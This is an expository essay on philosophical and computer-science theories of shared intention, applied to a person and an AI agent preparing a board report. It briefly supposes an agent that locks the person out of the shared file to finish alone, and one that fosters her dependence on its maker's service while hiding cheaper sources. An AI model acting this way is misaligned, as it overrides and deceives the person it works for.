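# Shared intention between people and AI agents, and what recognising emotion adds to it

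## What is a shared intention?

A shared intention is a set of linked commitments, held by two or more partners, to bring something about together. These commitments guide how each partner plans and acts. Philosophers developed the idea to describe people doing things together, such as painting a house or playing a string quartet, but the question of whether partners share an intention also arises when one of them is a machine. Suppose a person tells an agent to "get the report ready for Friday". She wants a short version for the board, but her words fit a full version for the auditors equally well, and the agent starts on that one. Both are getting the report ready for Friday, but it is much less clear that they are doing it together, because they are working towards different versions.

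An agent here is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, though philosophers also use the word for human beings. A joint goal is an outcome that two or more partners pursue together, in this case a finished report on Friday. Common ground is what the partners both know, and know that they both know. The board's meeting is common ground if it is in a calendar they both use and each can tell that the other has seen it. The person's wish for a short version is not, because she has told nobody. Affect recognition means estimating a person's emotional state from face, voice, body, physiology, words or context. An agent with this capacity might detect that her messages have turned curt since it sent a first draft, and infer that something in the draft may be wrong. Whether this helps the agent share her intention depends on what a shared intention requires.

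### Acting together and acting in parallel

The philosopher John Searle posed the problem in 1990 with two scenes in a park, which *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig, 2007) takes as its starting point. In the first, people are sitting on the grass when it begins to rain, and each runs to a shelter in the middle. In the second, the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and they make the same movements because the choreography brings them all to that spot. A passer-by could not tell the scenes apart, but the dancers are doing one thing together, while the people running from the rain merely happen to end up in the same place, each with an intention that has nothing to do with the others.

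Since the runners' bodies move alike, Searle looked for the difference in their intentions. Most of the field has followed him in this. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, some philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe understand intention through intentional action and do not begin from a psychological attitude.

People can coordinate without acting jointly, so coordination alone does not distinguish the dancers from the picnickers. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, gives the example of two unsociable people washing up side by side in a cramped communal kitchen. They have to coordinate closely, and they may politely anticipate each other's movements, but there is no joint activity between them. Software makes this kind of coordination easy. An AI agent can keep out of the paragraph that a person is editing and merge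 its changes cleanly with hers, yet the two may have no more of a shared project than the pair at the sink.

### Bratman's five building blocks

Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) starts with a man who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month. His plan is partial, since he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house, but it already shapes what he does. He must find the means to carry it out, such as an airline ticket, and drop options that clash with it, such as going to Paris instead. Unless he learns something new, he also has reason not to reconsider the plan. Bratman conjectures that these demands of coherence, consistency and stability will also organise two people, provided that what each intends concerns both of them and their intentions connect in the right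 way. He spells out these connections for two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together.

First, each intends that the two of them travel there together. "Together" here means only what it would mean for two strangers on the same plane, because a richer sense would presuppose the shared intention that Bratman wants to explain. In the report example, the person intends that she and the agent prepare the report, and the agent intends the same. (Whether a machine can intend anything is a separate question, and we assume for now that it can.) An agent that aims only to produce a document does not meet this condition, because its aim covers its own part of the work but not hers.

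The intentions must also interlock, meaning that each traveller intends that they get to Boston partly by way of the other's intention that they do. Bratman's counterexample is a man who intends to get to Boston with his companion by throwing the companion into the trunk of the car. An agent that locked the person out of the file on Wednesday and finished the report alone would be a milder case of the same thing, because her intention would have played no part in finishing it.

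The third building block concerns sub-plans, which are each partner's more detailed plans for carrying out the shared intention. Sub-plans mesh when the partners can carry all of them out together. Bratman requires each partner to intend that their sub-plans mesh, and that they respond to one another in ways that keep the joint activity on course. For example, the agent adjusts a paragraph when the person cuts the chart it discussed, and she changes a sentence when the agent finds an error in the table it relied on. But their larger sub-plans do not mesh, because only one version of the report can go out on Friday, and she is planning for the short one while the agent is planning for a longer one.

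Fourth, each partner's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. Bratman mentions several possible reasons for this dependence. The trip may be no fun alone, neither traveller may be able to board the plane without help, or they may have exchanged promises. With the report, the reason is probably that she cannot finish the tables by Friday without the agent, and the agent has no use for a report that she has abandoned. An agent that kept polishing the text after learning that she had shelved the project would fail this condition.

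Finally, all this is largely out in the open, so that each partner can find out about it from the evidence. This condition ties shared intention to common ground, but it applies only to the structure of intentions Bratman describes. If the person prefers a short version but doesn't say so, the condition is still met, though the two will find it harder to make their sub-plans fit together.

This is a lot for anyone to have in mind, and Bratman allows that it may be only tacit. People may consciously think only "we're doing this", while being disposed to respond to the other's plans and to feel bad if they let the other down. He even allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role. He can accept this because he claims that his conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary. When they hold and function properly, people will normally be acting together. Finding that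 an agent lacks one of the five therefore does not by itself show that it shares no intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Velleman with an old objection to the first building block. To intend something is to settle it, and I can settle only what is up to me. If it is up to the person whether the two of them get the report out, it does not seem to be up to the agent, so it is unclear in what sense the activity is shared. Bratman answers with the fourth building block. Because each intention persists as long as the other does, the person can be confident that if she goes on intending to get the report out, so will the agent, and the report will follow. The encyclopedia compares this to intending to work on one's tan this afternoon, which is possible if one can reasonably predict sunshine. The comparison also makes the answer a little uncomfortable, because relying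 on the sun is not acting together with it. Relying on a colleague can be different, since he may be predictable because he has made up his mind. The discomfort is harder to dismiss with software, because prediction is how people deal with tools.

### Green paint, purple paint and the national anthem

The usual argument for requiring sub-plans to mesh uses the example of two people who each intend that they paint a house. One plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over, so intuitively they do not share an intention to paint it. Bratman can agree if each will insist on his own colour. But he requires only that the partners intend their sub-plans to mesh, so painters who are prepared to settle on one colour meet this requirement even if their plans currently conflict. He says a shared intention provides a framework for bargaining and shared deliberation, among other things,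 and there would be little to bargain about if every detail fitted from the start.

The person and the agent are in the same position on Wednesday, except that neither of them knows about the clash. The agent satisfies the condition if, on finding out, it would switch to the short version or at least raise the matter, but not if it would deliver the full version anyway because the wording allowed it.

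The person and the agent may instead disagree about the goal itself. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, one person intends that the two of them go to the beach this afternoon, while the other intends that they work all day in the library. They disagree about what to do, not just how to do it. Whether the report is more like the paint example or the beach example depends on how we describe the joint goal. If the goal is "a report by Friday", the short and full versions are two ways to achieve it, but if it is "something the board can get through before its meeting", the agent is not pursuing it. Bratman says that partners treat the joint activity as a common standard of success. That seems the right standard to apply here, and the person would not count the auditors' version as a success. If the agent is trying to produce whatever report she needs, it has the right goal and a mistaken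 sub-plan. If it is trying to produce any document that fits her words, the two of them have had different goals since Monday.

The anthem example tests a different part of the construction. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig describes four neighbours whose apartments open onto one courtyard. Each has chosen the national anthem as an audition piece. Each knows that the other three have chosen it too and that they practise at six with the windows open, but none knows that the others know this. Each intends that the four of them sing the anthem together, and brings this about by joining in at six. They sing it together, and all of them meant that to happen, but they do not sing it together intentionally, because nobody's plan includes the others as knowing participants.

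All four neighbours satisfy Bratman's first building block, so it cannot be enough alone. His requirements that the intentions interlock and be out in the open rightly exclude this case. A person and an agent could easily fall into the courtyard arrangement. For example, an agent might tidy whatever draft it finds in a folder at six, and a person who has noticed that drafts left there come back tidier might start leaving hers. Each would be exploiting a regularity in the other's behaviour, and her report would improve every night without any shared intention to improve it.

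Ludwig agrees with Bratman on the main points but disagrees about how strict the conditions should be. One of his objections is that Bratman requires sub-plans to mesh completely. Suppose Sue and Jake agree to paint half the house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise, but through a misunderstanding Jake starts some way further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the other's starting point. Their sub-plans do not quite mesh, but surely they still paint the house together intentionally. Partial mesh is not always enough, however. Suppose two gangsters from rival families have orders to kidnap each other and drive to New York. Each plans to lure the other to the same deserted lot, and each knows of the other's plan, but their sub-plans mesh only until they get there. Ludwig suggests that partners must intend to agree about their roles when the time comes to act,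 within some margin of error, though he admits that he cannot say exactly how wide the margin is. An agent that rounds its figures differently from how the person had pictured them falls within any sensible margin, but one that writes for the wrong readers almost certainly falls outside it.

Ludwig also objects that some of Bratman's conditions may support a shared intention without being part of what it is. People in a desperate situation might form interlocking intentions with little faith in success and no assurance that the others will persist. If they succeed, Ludwig sees no reason to deny that they did it together intentionally. A set of conditions can be sufficient even if some of them are irrelevant, such as a requirement that everyone in the group wear an orange hat. This seems a fair criticism of Bratman's list as an analysis of the concept. It matters less if the list is used as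 a guide to dependable cooperation, where one wants to know what keeps the partners' intentions in place. Butterfill observes that, after three decades, no published counterexample to Bratman's theory has won wide acceptance. That record is impressive, though sufficient conditions are easier to defend than a full definition.

### Searle's we-intention and Gilbert's joint commitment

Searle thought that individual intentions could not add up to a shared one. He imagined a graduating class of business students who all believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to pursue his own interests and thereby do his part in helping humanity, and each may believe that the rest are doing the same. They fit Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's earlier reductive analysis, but they are not cooperating. Searle concluded that the intention a person has when acting with others, the "we-intention", is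 primitive, meaning that one cannot analyse it into ordinary intentions plus beliefs about other people. He nevertheless held that it exists wholly in the individual mind. Someone who believes he is helping to push a stalled car can have the we-intention "we are pushing the car" even if the other man is not pushing, or does not exist.

On Searle's view, the person may still have a complete we-intention to prepare the report with the agent even if the agent has crashed without her noticing. But she has no one to share that intention with, and according to the encyclopedia, Searle does not say how several people's we-intentions must relate to form a shared intention. That relation is most of what one wants to know about joint work between a person and a machine.

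Margaret Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) starts from the relation between the people acting. In her example, Marta and José are walking to the bank when José stops. José owes it to Marta to continue, and she, unlike a bystander, is in a position to demand that he walk on and to rebuke him for stopping. Unless they have some special understanding, he also needs her agreement to leave without fault. Gilbert traces all this to a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness for it under conditions of common knowledge, and which none of them can cancel alone. On her account, people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse that goal "as a body", which means that their individual actions should together emulate a single endorser of it. The resulting obligations are not moral ones, and they hold even between partners in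 a crime, who may well have decisive moral reasons to ignore them.

Surprisingly, Gilbert's theory allows people to have a collective goal that none of them personally wants. Marta may plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José to complain about his knee, both to get out of the walk, and Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, think this refutes her account. In their counterexample, volunteers publicly agree to build a bridge for a government at war, but every one of them is secretly a conscientious objector. They lose equipment and mix the concrete badly, and the bridge never goes up. By Gilbert's standards they have a joint commitment to build it, but an official who reported that they shared no intention to do so would be right. Gilbert could reply that they were never truly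 ready to commit themselves. Kopec and Miller then change the story so that the volunteers start out sincere and turn to sabotage later. Once they do, they still seem to have a joint commitment without a shared intention.

They also argue that people can share an intention without a joint commitment. A store manager stops two strangers and offers each a $500 gift certificate if together they can bring the ingredients for an ice cream sundae to a checkout within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can speak. They glance at each other and sprint to opposite sides of the store. If one of them had wandered off to do her own shopping, the other would have been disappointed, but he would have had no standing to rebuke her because she had promised him nothing. This example is less decisive than the bridge example, because someone who thinks that the glance and the sprint express readiness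 will conclude that the strangers did make a joint commitment.

Bratman accepts that obligations are common when people act together and often help to keep a shared intention stable, but he denies that they are essential. Admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended self-interest as a virtue, could insist that they owe each other nothing and still play in a string quartet. Each would fit his part to the others' because he intends that they play the piece by way of meshing sub-plans. If Gilbert is right, a person and her agent share an intention only if the agent can owe her its work and she can owe it something in return, such as the sales figures by Thursday. On Bratman's account, we should look instead at how the agent plans and what it does when her plans change. Butterfill doubts that only one theory can be right. He argues that people can adopt any of several theories and try to live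 by its norms, so different cases of acting together may call for different accounts. Even so, Bratman's account is easier to apply to a machine, since much of what he describes would be observable in its behaviour.

### Sharing an intention and obeying an instruction

An agent can carry out the instruction "Get the report ready for Friday" without sharing an intention with anyone. As in the park, the visible result may be the same whether or not the agent shares the intention, but an agent that did would act differently if the week didn't go as planned.

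A person preparing a board report with an AI agent might get stuck because a colleague has not sent her the sales figures. In Bratman's example of a shared trip to Boston, if I know that you need help with your luggage, my intention puts me under pressure to help, because I intend that you take part in the trip. An agent that shares the person's intention has the same kind of reason to look for the figures, or to rearrange its work so that she can add them last. An agent that merely obeys has a reason to follow her instructions, but they did not mention the figures. If the board drops the report from its agenda and she forgets to tell the agent, the obedient agent will keep working until somebody cancels the order, whereas an agent whose intention depends on hers would stop or ask when it discovered the change.

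Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists the features that Bratman had earlier given for fully cooperative work: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support. An agent can obey a person without any of this being mutual. It responds to her, but she may forget about the task until Friday without letting anybody down. If they share the intention, she has a part to play as well, and she cannot change the template on Thursday night without regard for the agent working from it. Sharing an intention does not require being willing to help, though. Ludwig cites Bratman's example of two singers who intentionally perform a duet together although neither would help if the other faltered.

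An order can also start a shared intention. In an example from *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009), Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange a pleased glance and begin working out the details, and from then on they share an intention to go, without having made an agreement. Isobel, who stays at home, does not share that intention with them. A person who tells an agent to get a report ready is at first in Isobel's position. The person becomes a partner by taking on part of the work, and begins to do so if, for example, the agent asks who will read the report and the person answers. Whether they must also want the report for the same reason is a separate question.

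## Must the partners have the same reason for the joint goal?

A person wants a report by Friday because the board meets that day, and an AI agent is working on it because she told it to. They have a joint goal but no common reason, meaning a single consideration for which both of them pursue it. Some philosophers think partners in this position lack something that full sharing requires. Others think partners can have different reasons and still share an intention. The difference in reasons seems to matter little while the week goes to plan, but it starts to matter if the board cancels its meeting, because she then loses her reason for the Friday deadline while the agent still has its own.

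### Tuomela's group reasons

Raimo Tuomela distinguished two ways of taking part in a joint activity. People in the "I-mode" cooperate as private individuals, for their own reasons, while people in the "we-mode" act as members of a group. In *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, Tuomela names three criteria for the we-mode: a group reason, collectivity and collective commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all the participants must share the group reason.

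The case for this requirement rests on where the members' reasons come from. *Mind the Economy/Justice 164*, a column in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, explains that in the I-mode one starts from each person's motives and tries to build the joint action from them. In the we-mode, the group's purpose gives the members their reasons for doing their parts. If the group has one purpose and each member's reason comes from it, then all the members act for the same reason. An account of the theory in E-International Relations says that members may still differ over the details of the group's ethos, but must share some basic conception of what the group is about. In Tuomela's example, someone who rejects a stamp-collecting club's commitment to collecting stamps is no longer a member in any meaningful way.

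The collectivity condition supports the same conclusion. Tuomela compares the members of a group to people in one boat, who either all reach port or all fail to. Suppose the agent delivers a document that fits its instructions but that the board cannot use. If the agent did the work only because the person told it to, it has succeeded and she has failed. If both were working for the sake of the board's meeting, they have failed together.

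A review of Tuomela's *The Philosophy of Sociality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reports his complaint that Bratman's account has no room for "full-blown group reason[s]", because each person's reason for doing his part remains his own. Individualists therefore cannot account for the full range of social life. This complaint is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it leaves open whether people with private reasons can share an intention in some less demanding way.

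Critics doubt that the we-mode is a separate mode. Tuomela reports Ludwig's argument that a reductive account, which uses only the attitudes of individuals, can plausibly satisfy all three criteria. *Joint Actions*, a paper on Tuomela's distinction, argues that he cannot satisfactorily distinguish the we-mode from a "pro-group I-mode", in which individuals favour their group but remain individuals. These objections concern what a group reason consists of, so partners might still need one even if the objections succeed. Rowers who each row to reach port have a common reason, whether or not any of their attitudes are irreducibly collective.

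### Korsgaard's public reasons

Partners who share an intention must aim to make their sub-plans mesh, and one might extend this demand to the reasons behind the plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2009 passage by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard as suggesting this. She starts from the premise that personal interaction requires people to reason together. To reason with you, I must treat your reasons as reasons, that is, as "considerations that have normative force ...". Such a consideration is a public reason and no longer belongs to only one of us.

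R. Jay Wallace defends a related thesis, quoted in *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons*, that if considerations give me a reason to do something, they equally give other people corresponding reasons for action. On this view, if the board's meeting gives the person a reason to finish the report by Friday, it also gives the agent a corresponding reason, perhaps to help her or at least not to hold her up.

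The argument depends mostly on the premise that reasoning with someone means treating her reasons as reasons for oneself. But a person can take someone's reasons into account without adopting them. A host who cooks without meat for a vegetarian guest takes the guest's reason into account when planning dinner, but he may think it a bad reason and eat steak the next day. Likewise, an agent could choose the short report because the person needs it for the board, even if the board's meeting matters to the agent only because it matters to her. Joint planning does not seem to need more than this.

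Even if Korsgaard is right, her argument does not quite show that the partners have a common reason. If your reasons have force for me and mine have force for you, we share a pool of reasons but may still act on different ones. The order of explanation is also open to dispute. *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* uses Bratman's model of shared intention to explain why reasons are public. If that is correct, people have public reasons at least partly because they share intentions, so they can hardly need public reasons before they can share intentions.

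### Travellers, legislators and manipulators

Bratman explicitly allows partners to have different reasons. Suppose one of his two travellers to Boston is going to see a sister and the other to watch a baseball game. The five building blocks of his account concern what each traveller intends about the trip and don't include their motives. Each still has to find a seat on the same flight and avoid plans that would strand the other, because intending the joint trip requires this whatever their reasons. Bratman counts this room for different reasons as a strength, since people with very different outlooks often have to get things done together.

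A follower of Tuomela could reply that the travellers share an intention only in the I-mode, and the example alone cannot settle whether that is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a harder case, in which rival parties pass a law together although each finds the other's motives unacceptable. For instance, two parties might vote to abolish a farm subsidy, one to reduce state spending and the other to put intensive farms out of business. They have to agree on a text and keep their members to the agreement. It would be odd to deny that they passed the law together, and even odder to insist that the first party must have seen some merit in closing farms.

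Tuomela might say that the legislators do have a group reason, because they act as members of a legislature and its purpose is to make laws. But that purpose would be an equally good reason to pass the opposite law, so it does not explain why they voted for this bill.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), which defends the view that people and machines can form collective agents, reports the objection that two people who happen to meet at a bank, each for a separate strategic gain, might satisfy Bratman's formal conditions and yet lack any genuine collective agency. This seems a weak argument that partners must share a reason. If the two merely happen to meet, neither intends that they meet by way of the other's intention, so they fail the conditions. If they do intend this, and intend that their plans mesh, they look just like the travellers. The remedy the paper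 discusses is that participants must represent their activity as essentially collective, which two people with different motives could do.

Not every motive is compatible with sharing an intention, though. According to the encyclopedia, an overly manipulative motive might compromise it, as when someone does something with another person to control him better. An agent might help with the report to make the person dependent on a data service that its maker sells. Until Friday it may do everything a partner would, but it has a reason to hide cheaper sources from her and to keep her from learning to build the tables herself.

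Bratman also mentions coerced and deceived partners, but as hard cases for the view that a shared intention always brings obligations. He asks what one partner could owe the other if significant deception had produced the shared intention, so he seems willing, at least for the sake of argument, to count it as shared. Any limit on coercion and deception would restrict which reasons a partner may have, without requiring the partners to have the same one.

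### Joint persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, working in computer science, wanted a formal account of teamwork that would apply to robots as well as people, so they had to state exactly when a partner may stop. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the example of a convoy in which one driver leads another until the follower knows his way home. Each driver intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this.

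The arrangement breaks down if either driver makes a private discovery. The leader may realise that he doesn't know where the follower lives. He then has to give up the intention, and nothing stops him from speeding away. The follower may recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even perfectly considerate drivers have a problem, because each knows that such discoveries are possible. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on without him.

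Levesque and colleagues start with one individual's commitment. A person *x* has a persistent goal *p*, relative to *q*, if *x* believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep wanting this until *x* believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false. They describe *q* as simply a reason *x* may have for keeping the goal. In the report example, *p* is "the report is ready", and the person's *q* is "the board meets on Friday".

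An obvious way to extend this to two partners is to replace what *x* believes with what *x* and *y* mutually believe, meaning that each believes it, believes the other does, and so on. They would then keep the goal until they mutually believed it was time to stop. But a partner who privately learns that the goal is impossible cannot keep pursuing it until then. In lecture slides on teamwork, the computer scientist Peter Stone treats the drivers' original arrangement as too weak and this one as too strong.

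The solution is to let a partner's goal change form after a private discovery. On the later definition that Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, give, *x* has a weak goal *p* with respect to *y*, relative to *q*, if at least one of the following holds:

- *x* does not believe that *p* is true, and wants it to become true.
- *x* believes that *p* is true, and wants *x* and *y* to mutually believe this.
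- *x* believes that *p* will never be true, and wants them to mutually believe this.
- *x* believes that *q* is false, and wants them to mutually believe this.

Two partners have a joint persistent goal *p*, relative to *q*, when three conditions hold. In the notation, MB stands for mutual belief, WG for a weak goal, ◇ for "at some time" and □ for "always from now on".

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true: MB(¬p).
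2. They mutually believe that each wants *p* to become true: MB(GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p)).
3. Until MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q), they mutually believe that each has *p* as a weak goal: MB(WG(x, y, p, q) ∧ WG(y, x, p, q)).

The last condition creates the duty to tell. A partner who finds out that the goal is achieved or impossible stops working towards it, but is then committed to making that fact mutually believed. Usually this takes a message, though partners who see the same event together may not need one. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, since each party must do the work and also be prepared to show the other that it is done.

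A partner must also keep working despite suspecting that the other has given up. Each can count on the other to speak up if the goal has become futile, and the project would fall apart if everyone quit at the first doubt. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe joint activity in general as having an overhead, in return for which partners can share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

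The 1990 definition of a weak goal lacked the clause about *q*. So, oddly, a partner who privately learned that the reason for *p* no longer held had to keep *p* as a goal until the other partner knew too. Under Smith and Cohen's clause, she may drop the goal at once, but she still has to tell him.

In Cohen and Levesque's account, both partners hold the joint goal relative to the same *q*, but this does not mean that Cohen and Levesque side with Tuomela, because *q* need not be the partners' reason for the goal. Levesque and colleagues mention in a footnote that "*q* is false" could mean that the partners have an unresolvable disagreement, or just that an expiry date has passed. The fact that a date has not yet passed is not a reason to drive in a convoy. So *q* may be a motive the partners share, or only a condition that lets them both drop the goal when it becomes false.

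### The cancelled meeting

On Wednesday the board cancels Friday's meeting. The person's *q*, that the board meets on Friday, is now false, but the agent's *q*, that she told it to do the work, is still true. What follows depends on how their commitments connect.

Suppose first that the partners' goals have the same content but are not connected, so each has a persistent goal of their own. If she hears about the cancellation first, she stops. Her commitment doesn't require her to tell the agent, which carries on and produces a report on Friday that nobody wants. If the agent hears first, perhaps from a calendar notice, it still carries on, because the cancellation doesn't affect its reason for pursuing the goal. In either case both have kept their commitments, even though in the second she goes on checking tables until she happens to look at the calendar.

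A joint persistent goal relative to the meeting would change this. Whoever first hears that the meeting is off may stop but must tell the other, who has good reason to continue until then. Once she has told the agent and it has acknowledged the message, they can both treat the commitment as over. Without the acknowledgement, she cannot be sure that the agent has stopped. Smith and Cohen describe a similar exchange for finished work, in which the helper reports that the task is done and the requester confirms that she believes it.

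Most work with an agent begins with a request, and Smith and Cohen describe a third arrangement for this case. The person asks the agent to draft the report, and the agent confirms. Smith and Cohen show that under normal circumstances, a request and a confirmation together create a joint persistent goal. This goal is relative to the person's own commitment to getting the draft, and her commitment is relative to the meeting.

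This works well if she hears of the cancellation first. She must tell the agent, and her withdrawal releases it from the task. But if the agent hears first, its own *q* has not changed. She is still committed because she still thinks the board is meeting, and nothing in the definitions obliges the agent to correct her. A considerate agent would tell her anyway, which could save her two days' work. To make telling her a duty, they would both have to make the meeting a condition of the joint goal.

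The agent can also be the first to lose its reason, for example if her manager moves the agent to another job on Thursday while she still has her own reason. The agent then tells her that it will no longer pursue the goal, which Smith and Cohen call reneging. The joint commitment ends, but she still wants to get the report out and looks for another way to do it.

The definitions work less well when someone changes her mind. If the board is still going to meet but the person simply loses interest in the report, one would like to say that she has violated a joint commitment. Smith and Cohen concede that, under their model, one can only conclude that there was never a joint persistent goal.

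A system that implements this theory can easily leave out *q*. In *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, Hoffman and Breazeal used joint intention theory to design a humanoid robot that works on tasks with a person. They accept that teammates must tell each other when a goal has become irrelevant. But their software represents an action by a trigger, something to execute, an object and a condition for ending. If the goal is to switch a button on, the robot presses until the button is on. The software does not separately record why anybody wanted it on, so some other mechanism would have to update the robot's plan if the button no longer mattered.

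### When a difference in reasons matters

A difference in the partners' reasons often has no effect on what they do together. The traveller with a sister in Boston and the traveller with a baseball ticket board the same plane, and neither needs to ask why the other is going. They would still fail Tuomela's requirement, because partners in the we-mode must have a group reason even where private reasons would lead them to do the same things. That may be right as an account of acting as a group, but it is hard to see what the requirement adds here for judging whether two partners will work well together.

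In other cases the difference in reasons changes the details of the plan. The person wants the report for the board, so a short version is better than a long one. If the agent's only reason is "She told me to", it has no basis for choosing between them. Korsgaard's argument applies most directly here, because partners who compare sub-plans are reasoning together about what counts in favour of each. Even so, the agent only has to know her reason and give it weight in the plan. It need not adopt the reason as its own, just as the host need not become a vegetarian. The rival parties can manage with less, because they can negotiate the wording of the bill until both will vote for it, without discussing their motives.

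When the partners' different reasons affect when to stop, knowing each other's reasons is no longer enough. The agent may know that its human partner wants the report for Friday's board meeting, and still have its own reason to finish it if the meeting is cancelled. Korsgaard's pool of reasons does not help much either. If each partner's reason counts for both, the cancellation removes the human's reason but leaves the agent's. A group reason of Tuomela's kind would solve the problem if the meeting was the purpose of the whole enterprise, because both partners would then lose their reason to continue together.

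But partners can agree on when to stop without having the same reason for starting. The travellers could agree to call off the trip if the fare goes above $400, even though one is going for a sister and the other for a ball game. The person could tell the agent that the report is for Friday's meeting and that whoever hears of a change should tell the other. The meeting would then be their common *q*, though the agent would still be working because she told it to.

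Such an agreement covers only what the partners thought of in advance. The board might meet on Friday but postpone the decision that the report was supposed to inform. The agreed condition still holds, so an agent that merely checks the calendar will keep drafting. An agent working for the sake of the board's decision would have grounds to stop and tell her. The strongest practical argument for a common reason is that both partners can use it to recognise when to stop in situations that neither of them foresaw.

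## Can an AI agent hold its side of a shared intention?

Bratman's theory requires partners to have intentions about their joint work, and Cohen and Levesque's also requires them to have beliefs about each other's beliefs. An agent can write "I'll finish the tables by Thursday so that you can add the figures", as a partner with such intentions and beliefs would. Sceptics think the agent has neither. They think it produces a partner's words and actions without meaning anything by them, and that the person is working alone with an elaborate tool.

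### The authenticity objection

Yan (2025), in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, gives a clear version of this objection. Yan describes four roles that an AI system could take in a group of learners. It could be an instrument that carries out commands, an assistant that makes unsolicited suggestions, a co-learner that takes on part of the problem, or a peer with a persona and a point of view. As a peer it might play devil's advocate in a debate about ethics, or even pass for an ordinary member of a student team. Yan thinks that such a system could be an excellent *functional* collaborator but never an *authentic* one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

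1. Authentic collaborators share mental states such as goals and beliefs, and each understands that the other has a separate mind.
2. Only conscious beings who understand what their words mean can do this.
3. AI systems are not conscious and do not understand what their words mean.
4. So AI systems cannot be authentic collaborators.

Bratman could accept much of the claim about shared mental states, since on his account partners intend to act through each other's intentions and so must have some idea of them. It is harder to see why this requires consciousness. Yan cites Bratman on shared intentionality, but Bratman identifies an intention by its role in planning, and a man who intends to fly to Boston next month still intends it while he is asleep. Yan could reply that the man will be aware of his plan when he wakes, whereas an agent never will. That may be a real difference, but Yan would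 need a further argument to show that it matters for planning a trip together.

Yan supports the claim about AI systems by saying it is widely held and citing sources that include Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing what the symbols meant. If he is right, following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, which would be a serious problem for an agent that did nothing else. But the argument does not settle whether a machine could be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. Yan's claim may well be true, though it is less certain than the wording suggests.

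The contrast between functional and authentic collaboration is also too coarse. Yan defines functional collaboration by observable behaviour that leads to a good outcome, such as taking turns, acting as the critic, or using language that signals attention to a partner's goals. An agent that merely obeyed instructions could do all this as long as nothing went wrong. An agent that adapted to the person's plans would be a much better partner, even if it was not conscious, but Yan's two categories do not distinguish it from the obedient one.

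Zhang and Varshney make a more specific objection in *Conceptualizing Agency*. They imagine a playwright who replaces an actor with an AI tool that reads the lines aloud. He could ask an actor why she paused before the last word, and she could answer or change her mind. Each would know what they were both trying to do, and know that the other knew it. Zhang and Varshney call this "plural self-consciousness", a term from the philosopher Rödl. The tool may read well, but on their view it cannot give or accept reasons. They argue that even a perfect model of human mental states would not amount to mutual recognition.

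This seems partly right. If the playwright asks the tool why it paused and it produces a plausible explanation unrelated to what caused the pause, it has not given its reason. But he could test for this. Suppose the tool replies that the pause lets a joke land, he tells it that the line is not a joke, and it then reads that line and others like it differently. The reason now affects the performance, as it would with an actor. Zhang and Varshney would presumably still call this a simulation. They may be right, but then no behaviour could count against their view, and nobody could use it to tell a better artificial partner from a worse one.

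Zhang and Varshney also worry that the person may lose track of her own actions. Following Anscombe, they hold that someone who acts intentionally can say what she is doing and why without observing herself. An artist who lets an AI tool shade part of a drawing may be able to say only that the tool did it that way. Something similar happens when people work together. Sailors in a storm haul on ropes without knowing the captain's whole plan, but they can refer the question "why?" to him, which the philosopher Laurence calls epistemic deferment. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this sense, because it has no understanding to defer to. On their view, if the agent has moved half of the report into an appendix and the person cannot say why, nobody else can either.

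### Intention as a role in behaviour

Functional accounts answer the authenticity objection by defining an intention by the part it plays in producing behaviour. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes one such account, by the philosopher Christian List. For List, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. He uses this definition to argue that firms and nation states are agents, and thinks agency can exist in electronic hardware too.

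An AI agent working on a report might have a record that the tables are unfinished and a goal to have them finished by Friday, and edit the file because of both. That would satisfy List's definition. A thermostat comes uncomfortably close to satisfying it too, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches on the heating.

Fourie describes two ways to resist this approach. Velasquez, writing about corporations, distinguishes *intrinsic* intentionality, which people have because their beliefs and purposes reside in conscious minds, from *as-if* intentionality, which we ascribe to a company by analogy or legal convention. Yan's distinction is similar, and both leave open why joint planning should require the intrinsic kind. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms that come from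 its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that current language models do not meet these conditions. But it is not obvious that an agent needs a stake in its own survival to be a partner in preparing a report.

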